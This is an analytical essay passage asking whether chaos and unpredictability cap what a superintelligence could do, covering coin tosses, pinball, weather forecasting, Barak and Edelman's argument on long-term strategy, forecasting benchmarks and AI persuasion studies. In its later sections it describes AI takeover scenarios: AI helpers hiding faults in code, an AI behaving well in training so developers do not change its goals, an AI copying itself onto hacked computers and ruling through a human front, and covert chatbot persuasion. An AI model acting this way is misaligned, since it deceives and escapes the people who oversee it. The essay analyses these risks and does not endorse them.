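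Weis said that many organisations with large collections of graphics chips could now break 1,024-bit keys. A defender can use longer keys, and by the same formula a 2,048-bit key takes about a billion times as much work to break as a 1,024-bit one. This is the kind of barrier Adams has in mind. It would stop a superintelligence that had only faster machines and better code, but not one that found a better way to factor, which no theorem rules out, or one that had a large quantum computer, for which a fast factoring method already exists.

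## Coin flips, chaos and the limits of prediction

Faster computers help people to break RSA keys but not to call coin tosses, which are hard to predict because information is missing.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein opens his 2025 essay in the journal Liberties, *What AI Cannot Do, Not Now, Not Ever*, by announcing that he is about to flip a coin and asking the reader to predict the result. He writes that a reader who gets it right is lucky, because the result depends on factors that the reader could not identify before the flip. Someone who knew everything relevant could predict the toss, so he attributes the problem to "the absence of essential information" rather than randomness.

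His longer paper, *The AI Calculation Debate* (2024), takes its title from an old dispute about whether central planners could ever gather enough information to run an economy. In it, he extends the argument to elections and pop stardom, and grants that no human could have predicted those outcomes either. According to The Regulatory Review's *Taking AI Ignorance Seriously* (2025), Sunstein also concedes that an AI might predict even the most complex events if it knew "everything about everything". He accepts that its probability ranges may narrow as it improves, but thinks that for some problems they will never narrow much.

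So Sunstein's limit applies to any forecaster with the same information, human or machine. It leaves open how much of the missing information a better forecaster could obtain. For a coin flip, that depends on when the forecaster has to predict the result.

### Three ways to call a coin

Suppose a coin leaves the thumb at 2.4 metres a second, turning over 38 times a second. It falls back into the hand about half a second later, after between 18 and 19 turns. Half a turn more would change heads to tails, so an error of 3 per cent in the speed or the spin is enough to spoil the prediction. But someone who used a camera to measure both to within 0.1 per cent would nearly always predict the result correctly. The error grows only in proportion to the time in the air, so a coin caught in the hand is not a chaotic system.

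The mathematician Persi Diaconis has a machine that tosses a coin so consistently that it lands the same way up every time. Diaconis, Holmes and Montgomery (2007) analysed human coin tosses in *Dynamical Bias in the Coin Toss*. When a person tosses a coin, it wobbles as it spins. If it stays flat enough as it wobbles, it never turns over, though it may appear to. In an ordinary toss it does turn over, but it spends slightly more of its flight with the starting side up. They estimated that it lands on that side about 51 per cent of the time.

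Bartoš and colleagues (2023) tested the estimate in *Fair Coins Tend to Land on the Same Side They Started*. Forty-eight people made 350,757 tosses, and the coins landed on the starting side 50.8 per cent of the time, with a margin of error of about 0.2 percentage points. The bias differed from person to person, and heads came up no more often than tails.

How accurately someone can call the same coin therefore depends on what they can observe. A caller who can't see the coin can be right at most half the time on average. One who sees which side starts up can be right 50.8 per cent of the time, and one with a good camera can be right almost always. More thought won't raise a caller's limit without more information.

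Still, intelligence helped people find the second ceiling. People could always see which side of a coin was up before a toss, but it took a mathematical theory to show that this was useful. Roulette players, similarly, could always see the ball and wheel. In 1961 Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon built a wearable computer that used the timing of both to predict roughly where the ball would stop. Small and Tse (2012), in *Predicting the Outcome of Roulette*, calculated that a player with such measurements could expect to gain at least 18 per cent of each stake, while an ordinary player can expect to lose 2.7 per cent. A superintelligence might find many more cases in which available information is useful, and Sunstein's argument does not include an estimate of how many there are.

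### Information that nobody can get

*The Structure of Opacity* (2025), an essay about questions that a superintelligence could not answer, points out that such a mind could infer more than people can from the traces of past events, but could not recover facts that left no trace. Other facts do not exist yet. When Sunstein asks for a prediction of his coin flip, his thumb has not moved, so there is no launch speed to measure.

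Quantum noise is a stricter limit on prediction. According to standard quantum mechanics, nothing anyone could measure beforehand determines when a particular radioactive atom will decay.

Thermal noise, the constant jostling of atoms, is a different kind of barrier. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023), from a research group that studies the future of AI, argues that no superintelligence could measure and predict this motion in detail without breaking the second law of thermodynamics. A being that could do so might sort fast molecules from slow ones and get useful work without putting any in. The claim is slightly too strong, since physicists can already track the jostling of a single particle. The second law still holds because recording and erasing the measurements uses at least as much energy as the sorting yields. But tracking every molecule in even a cubic centimetre of air is infeasible,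 because there are about 25 billion billion of them.

In *Origin of Probabilities and Their Application to the Multiverse*, the physicists Albrecht and Phillips (2012) estimated that random molecular motion in a person's nerves shifts the timing of a coin toss by about a millisecond, enough to change the result of a fast toss. If they are right, Sunstein dismissed randomness too quickly, and no amount of data about the tosser would let anyone reliably predict the result before the toss.

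### Twelve bounces of a pinball

In a chaotic system, even an error of a millisecond or an atom's width, which would usually be negligible, soon grows large enough to matter. Heninger (2023), in *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, calculated how soon this happens on a simplified pinball table. Three round disks, each 2 centimetres in radius, stand in a triangle with gaps of 5 centimetres between them. The table is flat and frictionless, the ball loses no speed when it bounces, and the player tries to keep it between the disks for as long as possible.

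If two balls approach a disk on parallel paths a tiny distance *d* apart, the disk's curvature makes them strike its surface at angles that differ by at least *d*/*R*, where *R* is the disk's radius. Reflection doubles the difference, so the paths then separate at an angle of at least 2*d*/*R*. By the time the balls have crossed the gap *L* to the next disk, they are at least 2*L*/*R* times as far apart as before. With a gap of 5 centimetres and a radius of 2 centimetres, that factor is 5.

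The error grows at least fivefold at every bounce, so after *N* bounces it is at least 5^*N* times its original size. An error the width of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, grows by a factor of at least 244 million in 12 bounces, to 2.4 centimetres or more. That is more than the radius of a disk, so one ball could hit the next disk in the centre while the other missed it completely.

The table shows roughly how many bounces it takes for different starting errors to grow to 2 centimetres.

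| Starting error | Bounces |
|---|---|
| 1 millimetre | 2 |
| 1 micrometre | 6 |
| Width of an atom (10⁻¹⁰ metres) | 12 |
| 10⁻¹⁷ metres | 22 |

Measuring the ball's position to the width of an atom is ten million times more precise than measuring it to the nearest millimetre, but it lets you predict only ten more bounces. Heninger grants that a superintelligence with better cameras and machining might outpredict people at eight bounces, which would require a starting error of about 50 nanometres. He argues that no intelligence could predict the path beyond 12 bounces, because Heisenberg's uncertainty principle prevents anyone from placing the ball more exactly than the width of an atom.

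For an object as heavy as a pinball, the uncertainty principle sets a much finer limit than the width of an atom. The principle limits how precisely position and momentum can both be fixed, and for an 80-gram ball at an ordinary speed it allows an error of around 10⁻¹⁷ metres. The LIGO observatories, which detect gravitational waves, already measure smaller movements in 40-kilogram mirrors. Atomic width is still a reasonable practical limit, because the surfaces of the ball and the disks are made of moving atoms. Reaching the finer limit would extend the prediction by only about ten bounces.

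A forecaster would also have to know about the surroundings. *The Structure of Opacity* recounts the physicist Michael Berry's calculation that the gravity of people standing near a billiard table makes the motion of perfect billiard balls uncertain after six or seven collisions. In a box of gas, the pull of one electron at the edge of the observable universe spoils predictions after about fifty molecular collisions.

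### The prediction horizon

Pinball is an example of a general rule. If small errors grow in proportion to e^(*λt*), where *t* is time, then a forecast that starts with error *δ* and can tolerate an error of Δ is useful for a time

*T* = (1/*λ*) × ln(Δ/*δ*).

The Lyapunov exponent, *λ*, measures how fast errors grow, and 1/*λ* is the Lyapunov time. In the pinball example, *λ* is ln 5, or about 1.6 per bounce. Making the starting error *k* times smaller adds (ln *k*)/*λ* to the horizon, so each tenfold reduction in that error adds the same amount. Heninger and Johnson call these logarithmic returns. Faster computers bring similarly small, fixed gains to brute-force search.

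The formula also implies that a chaotic system can be predicted far ahead if its Lyapunov time is long. The orbits of the inner planets are chaotic, but their Lyapunov time is about five million years, so astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead. For a system with a Lyapunov time of one second, even very large improvements in measurement would not make a forecast useful for an hour.

Even a forecaster with precise data may have the wrong equations or solve them badly, and better reasoning can correct both faults. The formula gives the horizon for a forecaster whose model is already right, so it limits how far ahead a superintelligence could predict but doesn't show how close people are to that limit.

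### How far ahead anyone can predict the weather

Weather is the most thoroughly studied chaotic system. The usual estimate that day-to-day weather can't be forecast more than about two weeks ahead owes much to a 1969 paper by the meteorologist Edward Lorenz. He argued that small errors in the atmosphere grow faster than large ones, which would make it harder to predict than pinball in this respect.

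Suppose that errors in weather features 500 kilometres across take five days to spoil the forecast for features 1,000 kilometres across. Smaller swirls of air change faster. In a standard theory of turbulence, each halving of size cuts the time to about 63 per cent of its previous value, so errors at 250 kilometres take 3.1 days to reach 500 kilometres, errors at 125 kilometres take 2 days to reach 250, and so on. However small the errors' starting scale, they take no more than 13.5 days in total to spoil the forecast at 1,000 kilometres. Measuring finer details therefore brings smaller and smaller gains, whereas in pinball each tenfold improvement in measurement brings the same gain as the last.

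Zhang and colleagues (2019) tested the estimate in *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* by running leading forecast models from almost perfect starting conditions. They too found a limit of about two weeks. They calculated that cutting the errors in today's starting conditions to a tenth of their size would extend useful forecasts by up to five days, with much less gain for small features such as thunderstorms.

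Weather forecasts now reach about ten days ahead. *The Quiet Revolution of Numerical Weather Prediction* (Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet, 2015) reports that this range has grown by about a day per decade. Heninger and Johnson guess that progress has been steady because computing power grows exponentially while the problem becomes exponentially harder.

If the two-week limit is right, an AI could extend the range of weather forecasts by at most four or five days. This is one of the clearest cases for the sceptics, but the human forecasters in the comparison already have satellites and supercomputers. The gap between the limit and what people could forecast was far larger in 1900, and most of the progress since then came from tools.

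Forecasts within the two weeks can also be improved. Google DeepMind's GenCast, a machine-learning model that produces a range of possible forecasts up to 15 days ahead, was more accurate than the leading conventional system on 97.2 per cent of 1,320 measures (Price and colleagues, 2024, *Probabilistic Weather Forecasting with Machine Learning*). It learned from past weather and does not solve the equations of physics directly. Decades of expert work on the conventional system had therefore not exhausted what the available data could show.

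### Whether the two-week limit is real

Vonich and Hakim (2025) challenged the limit in *Testing the Limit of Atmospheric Predictability with a Machine Learning Weather Model*. They used GraphCast, an earlier Google DeepMind model, to make forecasts for dates throughout 2020. For each date, they worked backwards from the weather that followed to find the small changes in starting conditions that would have given the best forecast. These changes cut ten-day errors by 86 per cent on average, and the forecasts stayed useful for more than 30 days.

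No forecaster could use this method in advance, because it requires data on the later weather. It could still show that good forecasts are possible, if the adjusted starting conditions were closer to the true state of the atmosphere. Vonich and Hakim tested this by running a different model, Pangu-Weather, from the same adjusted conditions. Pangu-Weather's errors also fell, but by 21 per cent at most, and the benefit peaked at four days. So the adjustments partly corrected real errors in the starting data and partly compensated for GraphCast's flaws.

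A more basic difficulty is that machine-learning models may not be chaotic enough. In *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig (2023) ran Pangu-Weather from starting conditions that differed only minutely. Such differences grow very fast at first in physics-based models, but they did not in Pangu-Weather. Taken at face value, its results would mean that the weather is predictable without limit. With starting errors as large as those in real forecasts, the two kinds of model behaved much more alike.

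A model can therefore forecast well and still give a poor estimate of how far ahead weather can be predicted. The same fault could explain GraphCast's 30 days, which would then reflect the model rather than the atmosphere. The two-week estimate is better supported, but it also comes from models and theory, because nobody can rerun the real atmosphere with one small change.

### What stays predictable

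Some things remain predictable beyond the prediction horizon. No one can predict whether it will rain in London on a given day next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January. Heninger and Johnson note that in simple chaotic systems the statistics are reliable even when individual events are not, and that a superintelligence might be better than people at working them out. Similarly, a casino can't predict any single spin of an ordinary roulette wheel, but it makes money because the average result over many spins is predictable.

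Heninger and Johnson add that this does not always help. In some systems the statistics themselves change unpredictably, and in others a small difference at the start leads to a completely different long-run pattern. Even in these systems, they think a superintelligence could find regularities that people have missed, but it could not recover most of the information that chaos has destroyed.

### Control in place of prediction

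Critics reply that the argument from chaos, like Chollet's argument from the no-free-lunch theorem, applies equally to humans, who have achieved a great deal anyway. Chaos would keep machines near the human level only if people had already found most of the regularity in the world, leaving only unpredictable systems, and nobody has shown that they have. The reply does not establish that a great deal of regularity remains to be found, but continuing scientific progress suggests that there is still some left to find.

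The critics also argue that a limit on prediction need not limit performance. Heninger writes that chaos sets a ceiling on a player's ability because nobody can plan a consistently successful strategy without predictions. But his own essay describes how professional pinball players avoid the part of the table where the ball bounces chaotically. They catch the ball on a flipper, aim it at a ramp that scores well and returns the ball, and repeat. The 12-bounce limit on prediction holds for a ball that nobody touches, but it doesn't limit a player's score.

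A player could control the ball even inside the chaotic region if the rules allowed a tap after every bounce. If each tap corrected the ball's path to within a tenth of a millimetre, the error would grow to half a millimetre by the next disk, and the next tap would cut it back to a tenth. The ball could stay between the disks indefinitely. But a forecaster who measured the ball's position only once, even to the width of an atom, would lose track of it after 12 bounces.

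Some unstable systems can be stabilized without measuring them. A pendulum on a stiff rod can in theory balance upside down, but the slightest disturbance makes it fall. If a motor shakes the pivot up and down fast enough, the pendulum stays up. When the rod leans, the shaking makes the lean slightly larger at the top of each stroke, where the pivot's downward acceleration tends to right the rod, and slightly smaller at the bottom, where its upward acceleration tends to topple it. The righting push is stronger on average because it acts on the larger lean.

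For a light rod of length *l* with a weight at the end, the righting effect beats gravity if

*a*²*ω*² > 2*gl*,

where *a* is how far the pivot moves each way, *ω* is 2π times the number of shakes a second, and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. In other words, the pivot's top speed must exceed the speed of an object that has fallen the length of the rod. For a 10-centimetre rod and a pivot that moves one centimetre each way, about 22 shakes a second are needed. Acheson and Mullin (1993), in *Upside-Down Pendulums*, kept two and even three linked pendulums upright in this way, although linked pendulums that swing freely are a standard example of chaos. The motor has no sensors and makes no forecasts.

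Speed can also replace prediction. A robot hand at the University of Tokyo wins every game of rock-paper-scissors without predicting what its opponent will choose. It recognises the shape of the opponent's hand within a millisecond and then forms the winning shape. Controllers in experimental fusion reactors hold unstable plasma in place by adjusting magnets thousands of times a second, correcting small disturbances before they grow.

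Where small errors have large effects, small pushes do too, which can help whoever is steering. In the early 1980s, NASA's ISEE-3 spacecraft still worked but had little fuel left. NASA used small, well-timed thruster burns, followed by several close passes of the Moon, to send it to a comet, which it reached in 1985.

### The conditions for control

According to AI Impacts, controlling a chaotic system requires making the same sort of change that the chaos amplifies, and making it faster than the Lyapunov time. People can influence the weather a little by seeding clouds, but no one has yet steered a large storm. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) points out that anyone who wanted to control the weather would have to adjust their inputs every day as new errors grew. The brain could be even harder to control. If chaos in the brain magnifies the random motion of individual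 molecules, a controller would need to act on molecules inside the skull more than once a second. No one knows whether it does, because experiments have found both chaotic and orderly behaviour at almost every scale from single neurons upwards.

A system is harder to control when an opponent can also act on it than when it is a lone pendulum. The opponent can cancel a small push before the effect grows, and can choose its moves at random so that nobody can anticipate them. A controller that loses contact with a chaotic system can no longer influence where the system goes next.

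These conditions rule out one kind of story about superintelligence. AI Impacts describes a version in which an AI confined to a box says something that slightly alters its listener's tone of voice in their next conversation, starting a chain of events that ends with factories able to kill everyone. No intelligence could carry out such a plan, because it needs exact predictions through many chaotic steps and allows no corrections along the way. An AI that could watch the results and adjust its plan would not need those predictions.

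AI Impacts thinks that humans, even with the help of narrow AI systems, probably could not compete with a superintelligence, because people are bad at many things that are not inherently unpredictable and because intelligence gives some advantage even where there is chaos. It also grants that an AI could beat people at pinball by reacting faster or avoiding the chaotic parts of the table.

### How to recognise a low ceiling

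To show that a ceiling on prediction is close to human level, researchers could measure how fast errors grow and how small the starting error could be, use these to calculate how far ahead prediction is possible, and compare the result with the best existing forecasts. The calculation needs a model that correctly reproduces the growth of small errors, which Pangu-Weather did not. Where no such model exists, they could give forecasters more data and computing power and see whether accuracy stops improving. A plateau would be stronger evidence if forecasters with very different methods all reached the same level. Otherwise, people, conventional models and machine-learning models might all be missing the same useful information, just as everyone who watched coin flips without noting which side started up did.

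To establish a ceiling on performance, researchers would also have to show that success depends on events beyond the prediction horizon, and that an agent cannot avoid those events, correct for them as they unfold or prepare for all of them at once. Calling a coin toss in advance meets this standard if the caller cannot touch the coin. Growing crops does not, because farmers who cannot know next month's weather can still irrigate, store grain and plant varieties that survive a drought.

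## Whether superior intelligence fades over long plans and in human affairs

Companies and governments have to plan for years that they cannot predict. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that this uncertainty would keep a superhuman AI from outmanoeuvring people. They expect AI to surpass people at software engineering, hacking, marketing and parts of scientific discovery, but doubt that it would gain much of a lead in long-term strategy, the skill it would most need to take control from people.

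### Engineers and chief executives

Barak and Edelman call a goal short-term if someone can judge the result on its own merits. Engineers can test a bridge design before anyone builds the bridge, and an investor can check next week whether this week's choice of shares did well. A plan to raise a country's income over a generation is not short-term in this sense, because nobody can judge it with confidence until the country has carried it out.

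In their view, people could lose control to an AI only if some powerful AI had long-term goals and if, in several important fields, only AIs with such goals could be powerful. The second condition matters because a scheming AI would face people who had their own AI engineers, analysts and security tools, none of which needs a long-term goal to be useful.

Barak and Edelman imagine two competing firms. One has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and the other is run entirely by AI. If most of the value of intelligence lies in short-term work, both firms have nearly all of it, and the second gains only what an AI chief executive adds. Barak and Edelman think this would be little or nothing. An AI chief executive might find a strategy like a queen sacrifice in chess, which makes sense only after working through thousands of possible replies. But the real world is much less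 predictable than chess, so such a plan would probably go wrong, and a sensible board of directors would not follow it blindly.

### Prediction error and the horizon

The main support for this view is a sketched curve of prediction error against time. Error grows as a forecaster looks further ahead, until it reaches the error of a simple rule, such as assuming that next year will be like the average year. Beyond that point, even the best forecaster can only match the rule, which takes little skill to apply. Skill therefore helps most with forecasts a moderate time ahead. Barak and Edelman quote similar advice from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who tells forecasters to skip questions that a rule of thumb can answer and questions that nobody can answer.

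The shape of the curve is plausible, but the argument depends on where it levels off. The invented figures below show how much of the variation in some quantity people can predict, and how much the best possible forecaster could predict in two imaginary worlds.

| How far ahead | People | Best possible, low ceiling | Best possible, high ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 98% | 99% | 99% |
| One month | 60% | 80% | 80% |
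| One year | 25% | 40% | 60% |
| Ten years | 4% | 5% | 30% |

With the low ceiling, the best forecaster's lead over people shrinks from 20 percentage points at one month to one point at ten years, as Barak and Edelman expect. With the high ceiling, the lead is 35 points at one year and 26 at ten. People do equally badly at long range under both ceilings, so we cannot tell from their record which ceiling is the real one. The researcher Kaj Sotala has argued more generally that limits on prediction do not show that humans are near them. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) also accepts that there is a ceiling on how predictable social systems are, but says nobody yet knows where it is.

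Critics in the online discussion of the essay also doubted that chaos applies to societies as it does to weather. The atmosphere keeps returning to the same range of states, so the effect of today's conditions eventually disappears. Wealth and technology have grown for centuries without settling into such a range, and someone who gains more of them early may keep the advantage.

Barak replied that the predictable part of the distant future mostly follows simple trends, which anyone can extend, and that the rest is noise. One critic answered that faster processes steer slower ones, so a planner can start from a slow change and work backwards to the quicker steps that would cause it. For example, a government that wants more doctors in twenty years can work out how many students must start medical school in ten years, and then what it has to build and fund now.

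A five-year forecast gives Barak some support, though it is only one forecast by one person. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year forecast of AI. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds that its technical predictions held up, including chatbots that write notes to themselves and the size of the largest training run in 2024, while most of its predictions about politics and culture did not. Nardo thinks such technical forecasts succeed largely because they take steady trends on graphs seriously. That is close to what Barak means by a simple rule, although few other people used the rule at the time.

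### The test scores of Swedish leaders

Barak and Edelman also looked at which jobs attract people with high cognitive scores. They used figures for Swedish men from Dal Bó and colleagues, who used the Swedish army's tests of recruits.

| Occupation | Average score | Standard deviations above the mean | Yearly earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 | 679 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 | 802 |
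| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 | 675 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 | 640 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 | 568 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 | 530 |

The heads of large firms earn three times as much as doctors but score lower on cognitive tests. Barak and Edelman argue that if the ability to process information were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1 per cent of scores, about three standard deviations above the mean. They doubt that firms could do better by hiring cleverer executives, since firms already pay their executives so much.

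But a modest average is to be expected if leaders need many qualities at once. Suppose that sixteen independent qualities, including intelligence, charm, ambition and luck, count equally towards running a large firm, and that the one person in a thousand with the highest total gets such a job. Those people would average about 3.4 standard deviations above the mean on the total but only about 0.84 on each quality, almost exactly the table's figure for intelligence. Extra intelligence would still help them as much at the highest levels as at the lowest.

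The figures also describe the people who get a job, who may not be the people who would do it best. Voters and boards choose people they trust, and many of the most intelligent people prefer medicine or research. Among chief executives, scores rise with the size of the firm. This is some evidence against the view that intelligence matters less as decisions involve more people, although large firms may just have more applicants to choose from.

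Even perfect data on Swedes would be weak evidence about a mind far outside the human range. The averages in the table lie within one standard deviation of each other, and there is no data on nonhumans running companies. The army's tests also measure only one kind of ability. Barak and Edelman think it is the right kind, because they expect an AI's main advantage to be processing large amounts of information quickly. But brains also read people, win their trust and judge when to change course, and a machine might become better at those things too.

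### Humans with AI helpers

The weaknesses in the Swedish data don't undermine the idea that a scheming AI's rivals would have AIs of their own, which is a good reason not to compare a future machine with an unaided person. Barak and Edelman add that checking an answer is usually easier than finding one, so people could use the ideas of machines far cleverer than themselves. For instance, undergraduates learn quantum mechanics, though it took many physicists decades to discover.

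But checking works best for short-term products. By Barak and Edelman's own definition, nobody can confidently assess a long-term strategy in advance, so a human chief executive with a cleverer adviser would often have to choose between trusting the advice and ignoring it.

It is also unclear how much the humans in such a team would contribute. Barak and Edelman note that teams of people and chess programs used to beat programs playing alone. No major tournament of this kind seems to have taken place since AlphaZero appeared in 2017, presumably because the people would no longer have helped. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) similarly found that combining human and AI forecasts about new businesses did no better than using the best AI model alone.

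People might still prefer a human leader because they trust humans more. Barak argued in the discussion that an AI would have to be far better than a human before people accepted it as the head of a company or a country. A critic replied that the AI could rule through a human front, and that plenty of people would volunteer if it made them rich.

A more serious worry is that the helpers may not stay loyal or keep to short-term goals. If a firm rewards its AI programmers for code that appears to work, some may learn to hide faults. Suppose the firm discovers this months later and trains the behaviour out. The training might produce honest programmers, or ones that look further ahead and hide faults only when nobody will ever find out. An AI that already had a distant goal might also behave well in training to keep its developers from changing it. Edelman answered that such deception would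 have to happen almost every time to defeat the argument, since people would need only some reliable helpers. A critic agreed that occasional deception would be less dangerous but pointed out that people might not be able to tell which helpers were reliable.

An AI whose advantage lay in short-term work could still cause trouble through simple plans that rely on that work, such as breaking into computers and copying itself onto them. Barak expected a continuing contest in which attackers and defenders would both have AI tools and neither would have a clear advantage. The outcome would then depend on who had more and better tools, rather than on whether societies are chaotic.

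Barak and Edelman give another reason to look at whole societies rather than individual minds. They argue that individual intelligence has not held humanity back since people developed language. Newton achieved more than Archimedes because he lived later and could build on more knowledge, not because he was cleverer. But knowledge and tools improved over this history while brains stayed the same, so it doesn't show what would happen if brains improved too.

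### Training over long horizons

In reinforcement learning, one way of training AI, a program tries actions and receives a reward when it succeeds. Barak and Edelman warned that if the only reward comes at the end of a long task, and each step may lead to a dead end, the useful signal shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. They also noted that reinforcement learning had achieved very limited success outside games and other simple settings.

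The mathematics is right, but the result depends heavily on how good the program is when training starts. A program with a 90 per cent chance of avoiding a dead end at each step completes a 100-step task about once in 38,000 attempts, so it hardly ever receives a reward to learn from. At 99 per cent, it succeeds more than a third of the time. Language models start out more like the second case because they learn a great deal from text before reinforcement learning begins. Developers now routinely use reinforcement learning to teach them mathematical reasoning and programming, so the essay's remark about limited success is out of date.

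Barak and Edelman's distinction between kinds of goal has held up better. Most of the successes have come on tasks where a computer can check the result, such as by verifying a proof or running a program's tests. No developer can let a model try a ten-year corporate strategy thousands of times and reset the world after each failure. Barak and Edelman could fairly say that this is why AI engineers arrived before AI chief executives. But that would be a limit on training data, not evidence that a better strategist could gain nothing.

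### Forecasting tournaments

Forecasting tournaments test prediction in human affairs more directly. The usual standard is the superforecaster, someone who consistently ranks among the best in them. Forecasting is one of the fields where Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI to gain no meaningful lead.

By mid-2026 the best AI systems had roughly caught up with superforecasters. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the benchmark's leading system, from the company Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in July, as were systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. Some of the benchmark's questions come from data series such as share prices, and AI had already matched superforecasters on those in May. The others come from prediction platforms, where people bet on or estimate the chances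 of particular events. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on these, which no AI had done before.

The human forecasts date from 2024, so the institute had to estimate how superforecasters would have done on later questions. *Not So Fast*, a reply from Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objects that the superforecasters had worked largely alone and seldom updated their answers, though they normally do better in teams. It also suggests that AI systems may be copying prediction market prices. Forecasts from an earlier model, GPT-4.5, correlated almost perfectly (0.994) with the prices it was shown. Copying can't fully explain Cassi's result, because its system scored better than those prices did.

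The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids the problem of old human forecasts by running new contests between AI systems and its own professional forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the average score per question of a team of the ten best AI systems against a team of ten professionals. A score of zero is a tie, and a negative score means the professionals won.

| Season | AI team's score against professionals |
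|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The last gap is far too small to be statistically significant. Four of the professionals still beat every individual AI system, but in an open competition on the same platform, AI systems held five of the top ten places in August, including first. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports those standings, and in it de Neufville withdraws the previous year's judgment that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. De Neufville has since begun working with an AI forecasting company.

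These results fit Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction so far, because AI systems have caught up with people but not outperformed them. They do not yet show whether the scores have met because people are near the highest achievable accuracy. If so, AI systems should level off at about the same accuracy; otherwise, they should keep improving and move ahead within a few seasons. The change between spring and summer 2026 was too small to favour either possibility.

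AI already does much better than experienced people on at least one forecasting task. Csaszar and colleagues took 30 technology projects that were raising money on Kickstarter and asked AI models which of each pair would raise more. They asked 346 managers the same kind of question, and three trained investors ranked all the projects. Nobody knew the results yet, and the projects had started after the models' training data ended. The best model put about 79 per cent of the pairs in the right order, compared with roughly 60 per cent for the best human. Most of the managers were far from superforecasters, and 30 projects is a small sample. But the result shows that when managers seem to be guessing, they can still be missing plenty of information that would improve their predictions.

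### Forecasts further ahead

Few of these contests provide much evidence about Barak and Edelman's claim, because their questions mostly concern the next few weeks or months. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) plotted accuracy against the time left before an event. Some language models beat the prediction market when the event was further off, but the market won in the last hours. The models therefore did better relative to the market at longer range, the opposite of what a simple reading of the essay would suggest. However, the market won late because its prices absorbed news faster, and the comparison did not extend to the years-long horizons that the essay is about.

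There is little evidence on how well even people forecast that far ahead. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, looked for large collections of long-range forecasts that had been checked for accuracy. It found only a few studies, all with serious limitations. For example, many old forecasts were too vague to tell whether they had come true.

Strategy also requires conditional forecasts, which predict what will happen if someone follows a plan and what will happen if they do something else. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that, about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts at the Forecasting Research Institute thought AI had improved since then but was still behind superforecasters, and they were preparing a new test.

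Human and AI forecasters also do badly at predicting AI progress. Alexander notes that in summer 2026 the best of both gave AI only a 5 per cent chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems that year, and it then solved one. This failure is hard to blame on chaos, because forecasters had underestimated the speed of AI progress year after year, and a better forecaster could correct a consistent error in one direction.

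### Persuasion

An AI with poor foresight could still gain influence if it were good at changing people's minds. Barak and Edelman were sceptical, and compared this to talking a dog out of a bone, where extra intelligence helps little. Critics answered that people often get the bone by training the dog or offering it something better, which another dog could not do.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report four experiments with 6,923 participants in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. AI models and human persuaders tried to change participants' opinions or raise money through typed conversations. In the opinion experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The table shows how much further AI moved their ratings than each group of human persuaders did.

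| Human persuaders | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching against the AI | 4.1 |

None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments beat the AI average by more than chance would explain. In the fundraising experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to a charity. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity increased the average gift by 6.6 pence compared with an unrelated chat, and AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

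The AI's lead over the debaters came largely from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while they took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write messages of human length at human speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. So the experiments do not show that the AI found arguments that people could not. But an AI outside the experiments would have no reason to slow down, and Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about superhuman persuasion now look mistaken for typed conversation, at least where nobody is asking people to act against their own interests.

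Most of the effect had faded among participants whom the team contacted again five to ten months later. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and that of human persuaders from 7.3 to 0.4, so the gap between them shrank from 5.6 points to 1.5. Barak and Edelman would expect this pattern, but each participant had only one conversation. A persuader who could return each month would not need the effect of the first conversation to last.

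In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested repeated contact under more realistic conditions. They recruited 3,160 people to use a chatbot for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against the user's opinion on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

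Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation moved them by 0.36. In a vote on a particular payment, those shifts would be about 1 and 21 percentage points. The main obstacle to hidden persuasion was that it had too few chances to bring up the subject. Velez and colleagues had expected nearly everyone in the first group to encounter it, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added economic news and suggested topics to the site, but 40 per cent still never encountered the subject.

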